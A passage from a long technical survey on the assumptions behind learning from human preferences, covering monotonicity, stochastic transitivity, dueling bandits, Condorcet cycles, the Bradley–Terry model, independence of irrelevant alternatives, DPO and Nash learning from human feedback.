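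This guarantee fails for complementary goods, which are worth more together than separately. Suppose one person values a pair of shoes at 10 and a single shoe at 0, and a second person values each shoe at 1. The auctioneer gives both shoes to the second person, for a total value of 2 instead of 10. If the pair were worth 1,000 to the first person, the auctioneer would make the same choice.

Demand queries can handle complements, because the first person can ask for both shoes at once. Lahaie and Parkes (2004) use them to test the algorithm's current guess about a person's values. The algorithm offers prices at which a certain bundle would be best if the guess were right, so a different choice shows that the guess is wrong. The number of questions depends on the length of the description needed for the person's values, so the algorithm needs few questions for someone who wants one of three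 packages. One answer also implies that the chosen bundle is at least as good a buy as each of the million others. But this inference is sound only if the person considered them all, or has preferences simple enough that they didn't need to.

### Sets of recommendations

Yue and Guestrin (2011) assume more than diminishing returns in their linear submodular bandits. In each round, an algorithm recommends a set of news articles and learns from the user's reactions. It receives in advance a measure of how well each article covers each of d topics. The value of a set is a weighted sum of its coverage of the topics, so only the d weights are unknown.

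If two articles each have an 80% chance of covering what the user wants to know about a topic, the first adds 0.8 to the coverage and the second adds 0.16. The same formula applies to every user, so the algorithm never has to learn how quickly returns diminish. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 articles from 1,000, but with 20 topics the algorithm has to learn only 20 numbers, one for each topic. Because the algorithm chooses articles greedily, its regret is measured against 63% of the value of the best sets. With d topics, this regret over T rounds of L articles is of order d√(LT), up to logarithms.

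Most of this saving comes from the known topics and the linear weights. Diminishing returns mainly make the greedy choice safe. The formula can also undervalue articles for a user who wants to study one subject in depth, since it gives the fifth article on that subject a value of only about 0.001.

### Asking for permission

An agent that asks permission before causing side effects can rely on a different kind of monotonicity, in which an extra permission never makes a safe plan unsafe. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) study a robot that must reach a switch without changing anything its user wants left alone. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or can prove that none exists.

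Suppose both routes to the switch go through the same door, after which one crosses a carpet and the other requires moving a box. The user would allow going through the door with probability 50%, and crossing the carpet and moving the box with probability 60% each. A robot that starts with the most promising route asks about the carpet first and needs 2.24 questions on average. Asking about the door first takes 1.7 on average, because a refusal rules out both routes.

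Permissions are complements, like the shoes. Permission for only the door or only the carpet doesn't give the robot a safe route, so counting safe routes would assign no value to the first permission. Zhang and colleagues instead count the minimal groups of features whose refusal would block every route. Here, one group is the door by itself and the other is the carpet and box together. A safe route exists exactly when the user has allowed at least one feature in each group. To prove that no safe route exists, the robot needs at least one refusal on every route.

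Zhang and colleagues prove that progress towards either conclusion is adaptive submodular if the permissions are independent. They add that greedy questioning is approximately optimal when the robot knows which conclusion is true, but this doesn't quite follow. If the robot knows that a safe route exists, the permissions are no longer independent. The box then has a 71% chance of being allowed, which rises to 100% once the user refuses the carpet. The expected gain from asking about the box also rises, which violates adaptive submodularity.

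In practice the robot doesn't know which conclusion is true, so the proposed rules combine progress towards both. These rules have no proven bound. In simulations of 200 layouts for each of several numbers of carpets, they asked nearly as few questions as the optimal policy. With 14 carpets, computing the optimal policy took about 41 seconds per question.

In the worst case the robot asks about every unknown feature, so 14 carpets need at most 14 questions. This limit assumes that a user who permits each change separately also permits them all together. But a user might not mind one dirty carpet and still object to six, and then up to 16,384 combinations could matter. In the door example, the robot could avoid this assumption by asking about whole routes, which also takes 1.7 questions on average, but this becomes impractical when there are many routes.

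### When people value more as less

People don't always offer more money for more goods. Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, asked 104 students what they would pay for dinnerware in a clearance sale. One set had 24 intact pieces. The other had the same pieces plus 16 cups and saucers, of which 7 were intact and 9 broken. Some students saw only one set, and others saw both.

| | 24 intact pieces | The same 24, plus 7 intact and 9 broken |
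|---|---|---|
| Students who saw one set | $32.69 | $23.25 |
| Students who saw both sets | $29.70 | $32.03 |

The extra pieces lowered the average price by $9.44 when students saw only one set and raised it by $2.33 when they saw both. Hsee's explanation is that people who see only one set can't easily tell whether 24 or 31 good pieces is a lot, but they notice at once that some are broken. Hsee found the same pattern with ice cream. People who saw only one serving would pay $2.26 for 7 ounces in an overfilled cup and $1.66 for 8 ounces in an underfilled one, while people who saw both would pay more for the 8 ounces.

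Real trading reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. List (2002), in *Preference Reversals of a Different Kind*, auctioned two kinds of baseball card packages, one with 10 valuable cards and the other with 10 valuable cards and 3 cheaper ones. Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) quotes Cass Sunstein's summary that inexperienced traders would pay more for the smaller package when they saw the packages separately, but more for the larger one when they saw them together. Experienced traders showed a weaker reversal.

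Similar violations occur with gambles. Hsee cites a study by Birnbaum and colleagues in which people sometimes valued a gamble that pays $96 or nothing more highly than one that pays $96 or $24 with the same probabilities.

People can also be nearly indifferent to quantity. Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil ponds, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. This insensitivity to scope barely violates monotonicity, but it can make a method that relies on monotonicity overconfident. If saving 2,000 birds is worth $80 and saving 200,000 is worth $88, monotonicity implies that saving any number in between is worth $80 to $88. With such a narrow range, there would be little reason for the algorithm to collect more answers, although people may have had no idea how to price birds.

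### Whether side-by-side judgments rescue ratings

A defender of monotonicity can reply that Hsee's students didn't knowingly prefer less. Those who saw only one set couldn't know that the other existed, and Hsee agrees that their prices don't strictly violate dominance. When people could compare the sets, they priced the larger one higher. On this view, the premise holds when people compare outcomes carefully and fails only when they judge an outcome in isolation.

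This reply doesn't help a method that pools isolated ratings from different people, because the combined data can violate monotonicity even if no individual's ratings do. No monotone valuation fits both isolated dinnerware prices exactly. A method could allow for errors, but each price would have to be off by at least $4.72 to make the two sets' prices equal. Allowing for errors also widens the bounds. In the two-team example, allowing an error of up to 1 in each stated value raises the maximum regret from 4 to 6.

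Ratings may still be usable if people see the alternatives together. Hsee's students gave prices in both conditions, so the reversal came from judging the sets separately, not from using numbers. In the simpler version of Dope, people likewise score several answers to the same prompt. The problem returns when an algorithm combines scores from different screens. Students valued the smaller dinnerware set at $32.69 when they saw it alone and the larger set at $32.03 when they saw both, so comparing these two figures still puts the smaller set ahead.

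The evidence for the reply is also weaker than Hsee's original numbers suggest. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated three of the studies with 403 people. When people saw only one dinnerware set, they clearly valued the smaller set more, by 0.76 standard deviations. When they saw both, they valued the larger set more by only 0.09, with an interval that included zero. For ice cream, the side-by-side preference for the larger serving was 0.33, a clearer reversal. Comparison removed the violation in both cases, but people didn't reliably give the extra dinnerware a positive value. SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a talk about this replication, suggests the supposed mechanism may be wrong.

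Some violations survive direct comparison. Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998) asked people to choose between two gambles:

- a 90% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $14 and a 5% chance of $12
- an 85% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $90 and a 10% chance of $12

Around 70% chose the second gamble, although the first gives at least as good a chance of reaching any amount. This is clear if we split the first gamble's 90% chance into 85% and 5%, and the second's 10% chance into two 5% chances. The first then pays $96 where the second pays $90, and $14 where the second pays $12, and the two are otherwise the same. Most people choose the first when the gambles are shown this way. So seeing both options helps only if people can also see how they match up, which is easy with two sets of plates but may be hard with two long chatbot answers.

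Side-by-side judgment can't make diminishing returns hold for complementary goods either. Someone who values the second shoe of a pair more than the first isn't making a mistake, and careful comparison would make this clearer.

Comparisons may also measure the wrong thing. Hsee argues that they track objective quality better, but that isolated judgments often predict a consumer's eventual experience better, because people usually consume one product without thinking about the alternative. Most chatbot users likewise see one answer at a time, so isolated ratings may be the better data if the aim is to please them, even where those ratings violate monotonicity. Comparisons look better if the aim is accuracy or thoroughness, which a user can't easily judge from one answer.

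The dinnerware analogy is limited because people can't discard a false statement in an answer as easily as a broken saucer. An answer with seven more correct points and nine errors may actually be worse. A fair test would add only correct and useful material, of slightly lower quality than the rest, and randomly assign people to rate one version or both. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect in the isolated ratings, the test would need about 30 people per version if the effect were as large as the replicated dinnerware result, and about 150 if it were as small as the ice cream result.

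## Stochastic transitivity: consistent rankings from pairwise comparisons

A reward model gives every answer a score, so its scores always rank the answers. If A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. A person can choose A over B and B over C but still choose C over A, and may choose differently on another day. Researchers therefore define consistency as conditions on choice probabilities.

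### Four conditions on three answers

Suppose people prefer answer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 70% and A to C 65%. P(A, C) is the probability that someone picks A over C, which is 65% here. Each condition below limits P(A, C) for any three options where P(A, B) and P(B, C) are at least 50%.

| Condition | Requirement | In the example, P(A, C) must be | At 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | P(A, C) ≥ 50% | At least 50% | Holds |
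| Moderate stochastic transitivity | P(A, C) ≥ the smaller of P(A, B) and P(B, C) | At least 60% | Holds |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | P(A, C) ≥ the larger of P(A, B) and P(B, C) | At least 70% | Fails |
| Stochastic triangle inequality | A's margin over C ≤ A's margin over B + B's margin over C | At most 80% | Holds |

A margin is the distance from 50%, so A's margin over B is 10 points. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option more than half the time, as A does here.

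If P(A, C) were 45% instead, people would on balance prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This Condorcet cycle violates weak transitivity and leaves no Condorcet winner among the three.

Strong transitivity can fail for ordinary reasons even when the order is clear. Suppose C is a copy of B with a factual error added, and A is in a different style. Perhaps 95% of people prefer B to C. The choice between A and either of the others is mostly a matter of taste, so A might beat B 55% of the time and C 60%. Strong transitivity would require A to beat C at least 95% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model implies strong transitivity, so it can't fit these choices exactly.

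### Finding the best option through duels

Researchers study how much these conditions help in the dueling-bandit problem. A learner has K options, such as K versions of a chatbot. In each of T rounds, it shows a person two of them and sees which one the person prefers. The regret for a round is the average margin by which the best option would beat the two shown. In the example, showing B and C gives a regret of (0.10 + 0.15)/2 = 0.125, and showing A against itself gives zero regret.

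Yue, Broder and colleagues, in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, propose an algorithm called Interleaved Filter:

1. Pick a random option as the candidate.
2. Compare the candidate with each remaining option in turn, keeping a win rate and a margin of error for each.
3. Discard any option that the candidate beats with high confidence.
4. When some option beats the candidate with high confidence, make it the new candidate and discard the old one. Also discard every option that was losing to the old candidate, even if the result was still uncertain.
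5. Repeat from step 2 until one option is left, then show only that one.

Under strong transitivity, if the best option beats the runner-up by a margin ε, it beats every other candidate by at least ε. About log(T)/ε² comparisons with the best option are therefore enough to eliminate any other candidate.

Strong transitivity also limits the number of candidates. The best option beats the current candidate by at least as much as any other option does, so a weak candidate tends to lose to a much better option, and the algorithm skips most of the ranking. The expected number of candidates is of order log K, which is about 6 for 500 options. The expected regret is then of order (K/ε) log T, and Yue and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

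Without strong transitivity, each option might lose most clearly to the one just above it, so Interleaved Filter could climb the ranking one place at a time. *Beat the Mean Bandit* (Yue and Joachims, 2011) measures the violation by γ, the number by which we must multiply A's margin over C to satisfy the strong condition. In the opening example, γ is 0.20/0.15, or about 1.33. In the paper's simulations with 500 options, Interleaved Filter's regret began to grow faster than the number of options when γ was around 1.3.

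Yue and Joachims's own algorithm, Beat the Mean, compares each remaining option with randomly chosen opponents from the same pool. It drops the option with the lowest win rate once that rate is clearly below the highest. Its regret bound rises by a factor of γ⁷, which is about 7 for the opening example and 17 for γ = 1.5. They suspect this factor is often pessimistic.

They also estimated γ from real users of a search engine for scientific papers, by mixing results from two ranking methods at a time and counting clicks. The users' preferences put the six methods in a single order. But users preferred A to B 55% of the time, B to D 56% and A to D only 54%, which violates both the strong and moderate conditions and gives γ = 1.5. Another triple, with preferences of 54%, 54% and 51%, would need γ = 4, but it doesn't include the best option, and Beat the Mean needs the γ condition only for triples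 that do. Sampling error could account for some of these violations, because the margins are small.

*Replicable Dueling Bandits* (2026) still makes such assumptions, namely a strict order and relaxed transitivity. It studies algorithms that should reach the same result when rerun on new data. When strong transitivity holds for triples that include the best option, its algorithm can eliminate several options at once, which improves the bound for large K.

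### Bounds under weaker assumptions

*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys what algorithms can guarantee as the assumptions weaken. The table omits constants and, from the third row on, the dependence on the margins.

| Assumptions | Algorithm | Order of regret after T rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Total order, strong transitivity, triangle inequality | Interleaved Filter | (K/ε) log T |
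| Total order, with relaxed transitivity and the triangle inequality for triples that include the best option | Beat the Mean | (γ⁷K/ε) log T |
| Condorcet winner | RUCB | K² + K log T |
| Condorcet winner | RMED | K log T |
| No exact ties, Condorcet winner not needed | Copeland Confidence Bound | K² + K log T |
| No exact ties, Condorcet winner not needed | Scalable Copeland Bandits | K log K log T |

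Assuming a total order helps little if a Condorcet winner is already assumed. For large T, RMED's regret matches the best possible rate, including the constant, and that rate is the same for a learner who can also assume a total order.

The K² term matters more until T is large. With 200 options, K log T exceeds K² only after more than 10⁸⁶ rounds, so K² dominates in any real experiment. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) avoids the K² term while assuming only that a Condorcet winner exists, and without the usual heavy penalty for small margins. Assuming a total order still improves some bounds. If regret counts only the better of the two options shown, the algorithm Winner Stays has a bound of order K² with a Condorcet winner and K log K with a total order. For 200 options, K² is 40,000 and K log K is about 1,060.

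Algorithms that rely on a Condorcet winner may never reach a decision if there isn't one. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2015) reports that data on search rankings regularly have no Condorcet winner, and that in some realistic settings one quickly becomes less likely as the number of options grows. The paper instead aims for a Copeland winner, an option that beats the largest number of others. A Copeland winner always exists, and if there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only Copeland winner.

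Changing the target can make the guarantee trivial, though. In the three-answer cycle, each answer beats exactly one other, so all three are Copeland winners and the learner has zero regret whichever one it shows.

The triangle inequality matters more when the goal is a full ranking. Suppose the top option always beats the bottom one, and every other pair is a coin toss. This satisfies strong transitivity, but only one pair gives any information about the order. With 1,000 options, the learner has to find that pair among 499,500. Busa-Fekete and colleagues report that even an approximate ranking of K options requires on the order of K² comparisons under strong transitivity alone. The triangle inequality rules out this case, because a large margin between top and bottom then requires margins between other pairs too. With both conditions, the number of comparisons grows only slightly faster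 than K log K.

### When a full choice model saves little

An exact formula for choice probabilities is a much stronger assumption than transitivity, but it may not greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) ranks options by how often each would beat a random opponent. Its algorithm compares each option with random others until the option's place in the ranking is clear. It assumes nothing about how the choice probabilities relate to one another.

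They prove that an algorithm that knows the Bradley–Terry formula, or a similar one, can improve on this by at most a logarithmic factor, provided no choice is close to certain. This is because for any set of choice probabilities, some Bradley–Terry model produces the same average win rates, so the Bradley–Terry assumption doesn't rule out the hard cases, where the win rates are close together.

The exception is when choices are nearly certain. An algorithm can then sort the options as a computer sorts numbers, inferring that A beats C once it knows that A beats B and B beats C. Sorting n options takes on the order of n log n comparisons, while the assumption-free algorithm may need n² log n, which is 1,000 times as many for 1,000 options.

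Relying on the formula can also make an algorithm fail when the formula doesn't hold. Heckel and colleagues started with a Bradley–Terry model of ten options and replaced a growing share of its probabilities with random numbers. Beat the Mean and an algorithm built for the Bradley–Terry model began to fail often, while the assumption-free algorithm kept working.

This result doesn't extend to Dope, the method that chooses prompts in advance. Heckel and colleagues give each option its own score, so learning one score gives little information about the others. Under Dope's linear assumption, all answers share the same few weights, which accounts for its large saving.

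An average win rate may also be the wrong target. If A beats both B and C 51% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, A is the Condorcet winner, but B has the higher average win rate (69.5% versus 51%). Under strong transitivity, ranking by average win rate agrees with ranking by pairwise majority.

### Whether individuals choose in cycles

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that some people had intransitive preferences, including between simple gambles. A simple rule can produce this pattern. Suppose someone picks the larger prize unless the chances of winning differ by at least 10 percentage points, and otherwise picks the better chance. The options are:

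- A: a 30% chance of $5.00
- B: a 35% chance of $4.50
- C: a 40% chance of $4.00

This person picks A over B and B over C because the prizes are larger, but picks C over A because the chance of winning is better. The cycle reflects the person's actual preferences and would recur every time.

Most observed cycles could have causes other than truly cyclic preferences. *Testing Transitivity* lists random error, changing preferences and differences between individuals. Random error is the easiest to distinguish from a true cycle. Someone with a stable ranking who answers each question wrongly 10% of the time produces a cycle in 9% of sets of three options, and someone who answers by tossing a coin does so in 25%. If researchers ask the same three questions twice, the person with the stable ranking gives the same cycle both times less than 1% of the time. Someone with a true cycle and the same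 error rate does so 53% of the time.

Changing preferences are harder to detect. Suppose a person ranks the options A, B, C on 30% of days, C, A, B on another 30%, B, C, A on 25%, and B, A, C on 15%. Their ranking is consistent on any given day, but over many days they prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 70% and C to A 55%, which is the cycle described at the start. So a violation of weak stochastic transitivity doesn't prove that anyone has intransitive preferences.

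In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober made this argument and reconsidered Tversky's data along with more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They asked whether some mixture of consistent rankings could explain the choices. Any such mixture must satisfy

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1,

because on every day when A ranks above B and B above C, A also ranks above C. This is a different condition from the stochastic triangle inequality, though researchers often call it a triangle inequality too. In the example the left side is 0.60 + 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.85, so the condition holds. Regenwetter and colleagues found that the data from many of the studies fitted such mixtures, and concluded that there was no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences.

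The test is lenient, because someone whose true preferences form a cycle would pass it if they made errors on at least a third of their answers. Passing therefore shows that transitive preferences could explain the data, but it doesn't rule out a cycle hidden by errors.

Later work has mostly weakened Tversky's claim further. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, note that early replications agreed with Tversky but that more recent research cast doubt on the evidence. *Risky Decision Making* (2016) likewise reports that newer studies didn't reproduce the pattern, and that few people made the choices that rules like the one above predict. In a 2015 commentary, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter criticised *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a brain-imaging study by Kalenscher and colleagues, for classifying people as intransitive with an index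 that had no basis in a model of choice.

Even very unstable choices can be transitive. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* found this in people with damage to part of the frontal lobe, using 15 choices for each pair of five items.

Weak transitivity therefore looks like a reasonable approximation for one person judging simple options, but the search data suggest that strong transitivity is much riskier to assume. Long chatbot answers differ in more ways than gambles do, so people may use more rules of the kind Tversky had in mind, but the experiments on gambles can't show whether they do.

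### Cycles among consistent people

The four rankings above could also belong to four groups of annotators, making up 30%, 30%, 25% and 15% of the workforce. Each annotator is then consistent, but majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The pooled comparisons look the same in both cases.

A reward model can't represent this cycle. If each pair appears equally often in the data, a Bradley–Terry model gives the highest score to B, which has the best average win rate, 55%. A language model that fully maximised this score would always answer B, although 60% of people prefer A to B.

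Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can reproduce the majority's preferences exactly when there are no Condorcet cycles. They also show that if at least three labelers each rank the responses at random, with better responses more likely to rank highly, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

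The result is less serious for reward models than it sounds, because the theorem applies even if the only cycle is among mediocre responses and one response beats all the others. Cycles may also come from having few labelers. Liu and colleagues describe a labeler who builds a ranking by repeatedly picking the next response with probability proportional to its utility. The probability that one response ranks above another then follows the Bradley–Terry formula. If the utilities differ, the majority preferences of a large enough panel of such labelers would therefore have no cycles.

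Their result on Condorcet winners is more relevant to training because it concerns the best response. If no response is vastly better than the rest, the probability that some response beats all n − 1 others falls roughly as n^(−1/2) with three labelers and n^(−2/3) with five. For 100 responses, that is about 10% and 5%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

These are probabilities under a model of labelers, not rates in real annotator data. To measure a real rate, several people would have to compare every pair among at least three answers to the same prompt. Data with one pair per prompt can't reveal a cycle. If each annotator submits a full ranking, the format prevents individual cycles but still allows majority ones. Three people who rank three answers at random produce a majority cycle 5.6% of the time, so a measured rate is informative only when compared with a baseline like this. Researchers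 should also report results for human and AI judges separately, since a cycle in an AI judge's choices is evidence about that judge, not about people.

### Learning without a ranking

When no single option beats all the others, a learner can aim for a von Neumann winner, a random mixture of options that wins at least half the time against any option. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) uses this target because such a mixture always exists. In the three-answer cycle, the mixture shows A 57% of the time, C 29% and B 14%, and each answer wins exactly half of its comparisons with the mixture.

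*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) applies the idea to language models. It uses a preference model that takes two answers and predicts how likely people are to prefer one to the other, rather than scoring each answer separately. The method then looks for a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two language models are each rewarded for producing the preferred answer. At equilibrium, neither model can do better by changing its answers, so no other model would beat either one more than half the time.

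The method also penalises departures from the initial model. The paper proves that, with this penalty, there is exactly one equilibrium. It also proves that the paper's algorithm, Nash-MD, converges to this equilibrium when Nash-MD can adjust the probability of each answer separately. The penalty weakens the guarantee, because a rival that departs further from the initial model might still win more than half the time.

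Real language models share parameters across answers. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves convergence for models with adjustable parameters. Its analysis suggests that simply training a model against itself may be unstable, so the method adds a step that keeps each stage of training close to the last. The guarantee covers the final model rather than an average of all the earlier ones, which would be impractical to compute for large models.

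Nash learning doesn't always protect minorities. Liu and colleagues prove that Nash learning without the penalty mixes several responses only if there is no Condorcet winner. If 51% of people prefer one answer to every alternative, the model always gives that answer, and the other 49% never get one they prefer.

These convergence proofs also give little information about how many human answers the method needs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the original analysis treats the preference model as already known. The proof therefore bounds the error from training, but any mistake in the predicted preferences carries over to the equilibrium. Another analysis covers learning the preferences from data, but assumes that the true preference model belongs to a finite set of candidates. Dropping transitivity removes the need for a single ranking, but the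 learner still needs some other assumption to generalise from the pairs people have judged to the pairs they haven't.

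## The Bradley–Terry model and independence of irrelevant alternatives

Most reward models assume more than a ranking. They assume an exact formula for how often people pick each answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person picks answer A over answer B with probability

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is the reward function. If people pick A 70% of the time, its reward is higher than B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Adding 10 to every reward changes none of the probabilities, so choices can only reveal differences in reward.

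For a larger set S, the logit model gives answer A the probability e^r(A) / Σ e^r(y), where the sum runs over every answer y in S. The Plackett–Luce model extends this to rankings by applying the formula for first place, removing the winner, applying it to the remaining answers for second place, and so on.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) follows when we divide A's probability by B's, because the sum cancels:

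P(A | S) / P(B | S) = e^(r(A) − r(B)).

In this model, the odds of choosing answer A over answer B depend only on the rewards of those two answers, so they stay the same whatever other answers are on offer. A learner can therefore combine choices made from many different sets of answers, because A has the same reward in every set.

### From choices to a trained model

In standard training, developers choose the reward function that makes the observed choices most likely. They then train the language model to maximize its average reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the initial model.

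Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. If a language model can represent any distribution over answers, the best one under this objective is

π(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π₀ is the initial model and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract two rewards. DPO puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts π directly until the observed choices are as likely as possible.

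Both methods use how often people choose each response to determine how likely the trained model is to produce it. Suppose the initial model produces A and B equally often and people pick A over B 70% of the time. With β = 1, the trained model produces A and B at odds of 7 to 3. With β = 0.1, the odds are (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1.

### Where the model enters a guarantee

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies rewards that are weighted sums of d known features. Fitting the weights is then a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features (see the statistical survey by Liu and colleagues).

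Let n be the number of comparisons and M the largest difference in reward between any two answers. If we ignore a small regularisation term, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error is at most a constant times

√((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)), where γ = 1/(2 + e^M + e^(−M)).

The error here is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward differences, computed over the pairs in the data. The standard argument for such a bound has two steps.

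1. At the true weights, each choice contributes the gap between what the person did and the predicted probability, multiplied by the feature difference. If people follow the Bradley–Terry formula, these contributions average zero, and their mean over n independent choices shrinks like √(d/n).
2. The log-likelihood curves by at least γ in every direction that the data cover. A small slope at the true weights therefore means that the best-fitting weights are close by.

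Step 1 requires that people answer as the choice model assumes. If they don't, the contributions generally have a nonzero average, and more data doesn't remove it. The fitted weights are then the ones whose predicted shares come closest to the observed shares, and they depend on which answers people saw together.

Even when the formula is right, the number of comparisons in the bound for step 2 grows quickly with M. Raising M from 2 to 5 multiplies it by about 250, because it is hard to estimate the size of a difference from nearly unanimous choices.

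A small average error also doesn't guarantee good outputs. In a four-answer example from Zhu and Jordan's paper, picking the answer with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons people make. Subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each answer's reward fixes this, provided the data cover the best answers well. Li, Yi and colleagues write in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) that data rarely meet such coverage conditions in high dimensions.

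### Three similar answers and one different one

IIA is implausible for text because two answers can be worded differently but be practically equivalent. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can reverse a majority's preference.

Suppose 70% of people prefer detailed answers, 30% prefer concise ones, and nobody cares which of several similar detailed answers they get. If they are offered one concise answer and three detailed ones, 30% pick the concise answer and the other 70% split evenly among the detailed ones, about 23% each.

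The logit model can match these shares exactly by giving the concise answer a reward 0.25 higher than each detailed one. But it predicts that the concise answer would win 56% of direct comparisons with a detailed one, and the true figure is 30%. A language model trained on this reward would move towards the style the minority prefers.

Xu and Dong's group got the same reversal with a trained reward model. For a question about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, they collected short replies from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also acted as the annotators, with instructions that favoured informative replies 70% of the time. After training on 800 pairs, the reward model agreed with the annotators on about 70% of test pairs. After training on 800 sets of one short and three informative replies, it agreed on fewer than half. The experiment used one prompt and no human annotators,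 so it confirms that the fitting fails on such data but doesn't show how often human data look like this.

The problem can grow as the language model improves. Suppose the model already writes in the majority's style 80% of the time, and developers show people four of its answers at random. By Xu and colleagues' formula, the fitted reward favours the minority's style unless the majority is larger than 66%. This threshold rises towards 80% with more answers per set, but is always 50% with pairs.

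### Query formats that avoid the reversal

Comparing two answers at a time or splitting a ranking into pairs avoids the reversal. The table covers one concise answer and three similar detailed ones. It assumes that people who prefer detail rank all three detailed answers above the concise one, and that everyone else ranks the concise one first.

| What people do, and how developers fit it | Share who must prefer detail for the reward to favour it |
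|---|---|
| Pick the best of the four | Over 75% |
| Rank all four; fit Plackett–Luce to the whole ranking | Over 41% |
| Rank all four; split the ranking into pairs | Over 50% |
| Compare one concise and one detailed answer | Over 50% |

Fitting the whole ranking errs in the opposite direction from picking a favourite, because someone who prefers detail makes three choices against the concise answer, while someone who prefers concision makes only one for it.

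To train InstructGPT, OpenAI split each ranking of answers into pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that fitting the whole ranking is more efficient with enough data, but their proof assumes the Plackett–Luce model. If many of the answers are near-duplicates, splitting seems safer.

Some training methods can go wrong even when people compare only two answers at a time. Inclusive learning is meant to produce each kind of answer as often as people prefer it, and it treats the log of an answer's probability as its reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short style with 10 possible wordings, and 40% prefer a long style with 100. Each short wording beats each long one 60–40, so the method makes each short wording 1.5 times as likely as each long one. The short style's total share is then 15/(15 + 100), or 13%, instead of 60%.

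### When a third option changes the choice between two

Psychologists call the near-duplicate pattern a similarity effect, in which a new option takes most of its share from similar options. A population with different but fixed tastes can produce it. Two other context effects are harder to explain, because adding a new option makes an existing one more popular.

Simonson and Tversky reported a compromise effect and an attraction effect in 1992. In the compromise experiment, people split 50–50 between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one. With an expensive camera added, 22% chose the cheap one, 57% the mid-priced one and 21% the expensive one. In the attraction experiment, 36% of people chose an elegant pen over $6 in cash. With a less attractive pen added, only 2% chose that pen, but the share choosing the elegant one rose to 46%.

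Under IIA, the odds of choosing the middle camera over the cheap one would have stayed at 1 to 1, but they rose to 2.6 to 1. A mixture of fixed rankings can't explain the result either, because under such a mixture, adding an option can never make an existing option a more frequent first choice. A model with several types of person could therefore handle near-duplicates but not these effects.

It is unclear how much this matters for chatbots. Frederick, Lee and Baskin found in 2014 that the attraction effect was common when experimenters described products with numbers, but mostly disappeared when people saw pictures or tried the products. Reading an answer seems closer to trying a product. Showing raters only two answers also removes the third option, although earlier pairs may still affect the choice.

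### People who disagree

Annotators disagree even about what the instructions mean. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that annotators have a lot of discretion in applying principles such as helpfulness and honesty. It also cites studies in which people changed their answers because they believed the answers would train an AI system.

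A 70–30 split between A and B is consistent with the Bradley–Terry model. It could mean that everyone leans slightly towards A, or that 70% firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B. If each person answers only once, the data look the same in both cases. The difference matters to a developer who wants to satisfy people on average.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much average value this can lose. It assumes that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with their own values, which run from 0 to 1. In the formula, r = k × value, where k measures how strongly a difference in value affects a person's choice. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves.

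Suppose that k = 5 and that 20% of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons with any other answer, and the other answers tie with one another, so no method can identify A from one comparison per person. Yet A's average value is 0.2, which is 2.5 times the 0.08 average of each other answer.

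This happens because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as preferences get stronger. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the choice probability only about four times as far from 50%.

With many answers and one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below (k/2)(1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k)). Nash learning, which looks for a mixture of answers that no rival beats, achieves this bound exactly. Gölz and Haghtalab's team prove that the standard reward-model method has a distortion of at most the square of this bound when training can move freely away from the initial model.

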